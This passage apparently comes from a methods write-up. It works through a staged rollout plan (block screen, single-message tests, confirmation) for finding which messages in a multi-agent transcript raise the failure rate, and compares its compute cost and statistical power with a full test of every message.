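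The block screen adds 90 rollouts at each of these points, for 8,100 activations. Suppose the failure rates at the five starting points are 50%, 52%, 72%, 70% and 94%. The recorded run ended in failure, so the rate at the end counts as 100%, and the blocks have shifts of 2, 20, −2, 24 and 6 points. The researcher keeps every block with a shift of at least 10 points, here the second and the fourth. The threshold is deliberately lenient, and a block with no net effect would pass it about 16% of the time when failure rates are near 50%.

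The screen left five points untested in each of the two blocks. Running 100 rollouts from all ten points takes 15,000 activations and gives an estimate for each of the 12 messages. The three messages with the largest shifts go on to the confirmation stage. If they are messages 9, 11 and 21, running one fresh rollout per arm for all three takes 101 activations, so 150 per arm take 15,150. The reported effects use only these fresh rollouts, with a correction for three tests.

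| Stage | Activations | Effect it detects with 80% power |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pilot | 900 | About 60 points, net effect of a block |
| Block screen | 8,100 | 16 points, net effect of a block |
| Single messages in two blocks | 15,000 | About 15 points, to reach the top three |
| Confirmation | 15,150 | 18 points |
| Staged plan in total | 39,150 | |
| Full test of every message | 46,500 | 26 points |

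The staged plan uses 16% fewer activations than the full test and is more likely to detect a single strong message. If one message raises the failure rate from 50% to 70% and nothing else in its block matters, it passes all the stages about 75% of the time. The full test would detect it only about 40% of the time, because it has to correct for 30 tests instead of three. The staged plan's confirmed estimate is also unbiased, whereas the largest estimates from the full test would tend to be too high.

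The compute saved depends on how many blocks pass and where they are. If all five pass, the screen and the single-message tests together use exactly as much compute as the full test, and the confirmation adds more. Splitting the first block takes 13,500 activations, while splitting the last takes 1,500.

The staged plan would miss a bad suggestion in message 14 that another agent corrects in message 15. Each message might have a 30-point effect, but the third block would show almost no shift, so the researcher would never test them separately. The plan would also miss several messages in different blocks that each have a 5-point effect, although the full test would miss those too. Splitting the third block with 100 rollouts per point takes 7,500 activations, slightly more than the 7,350 the staged plan saved.
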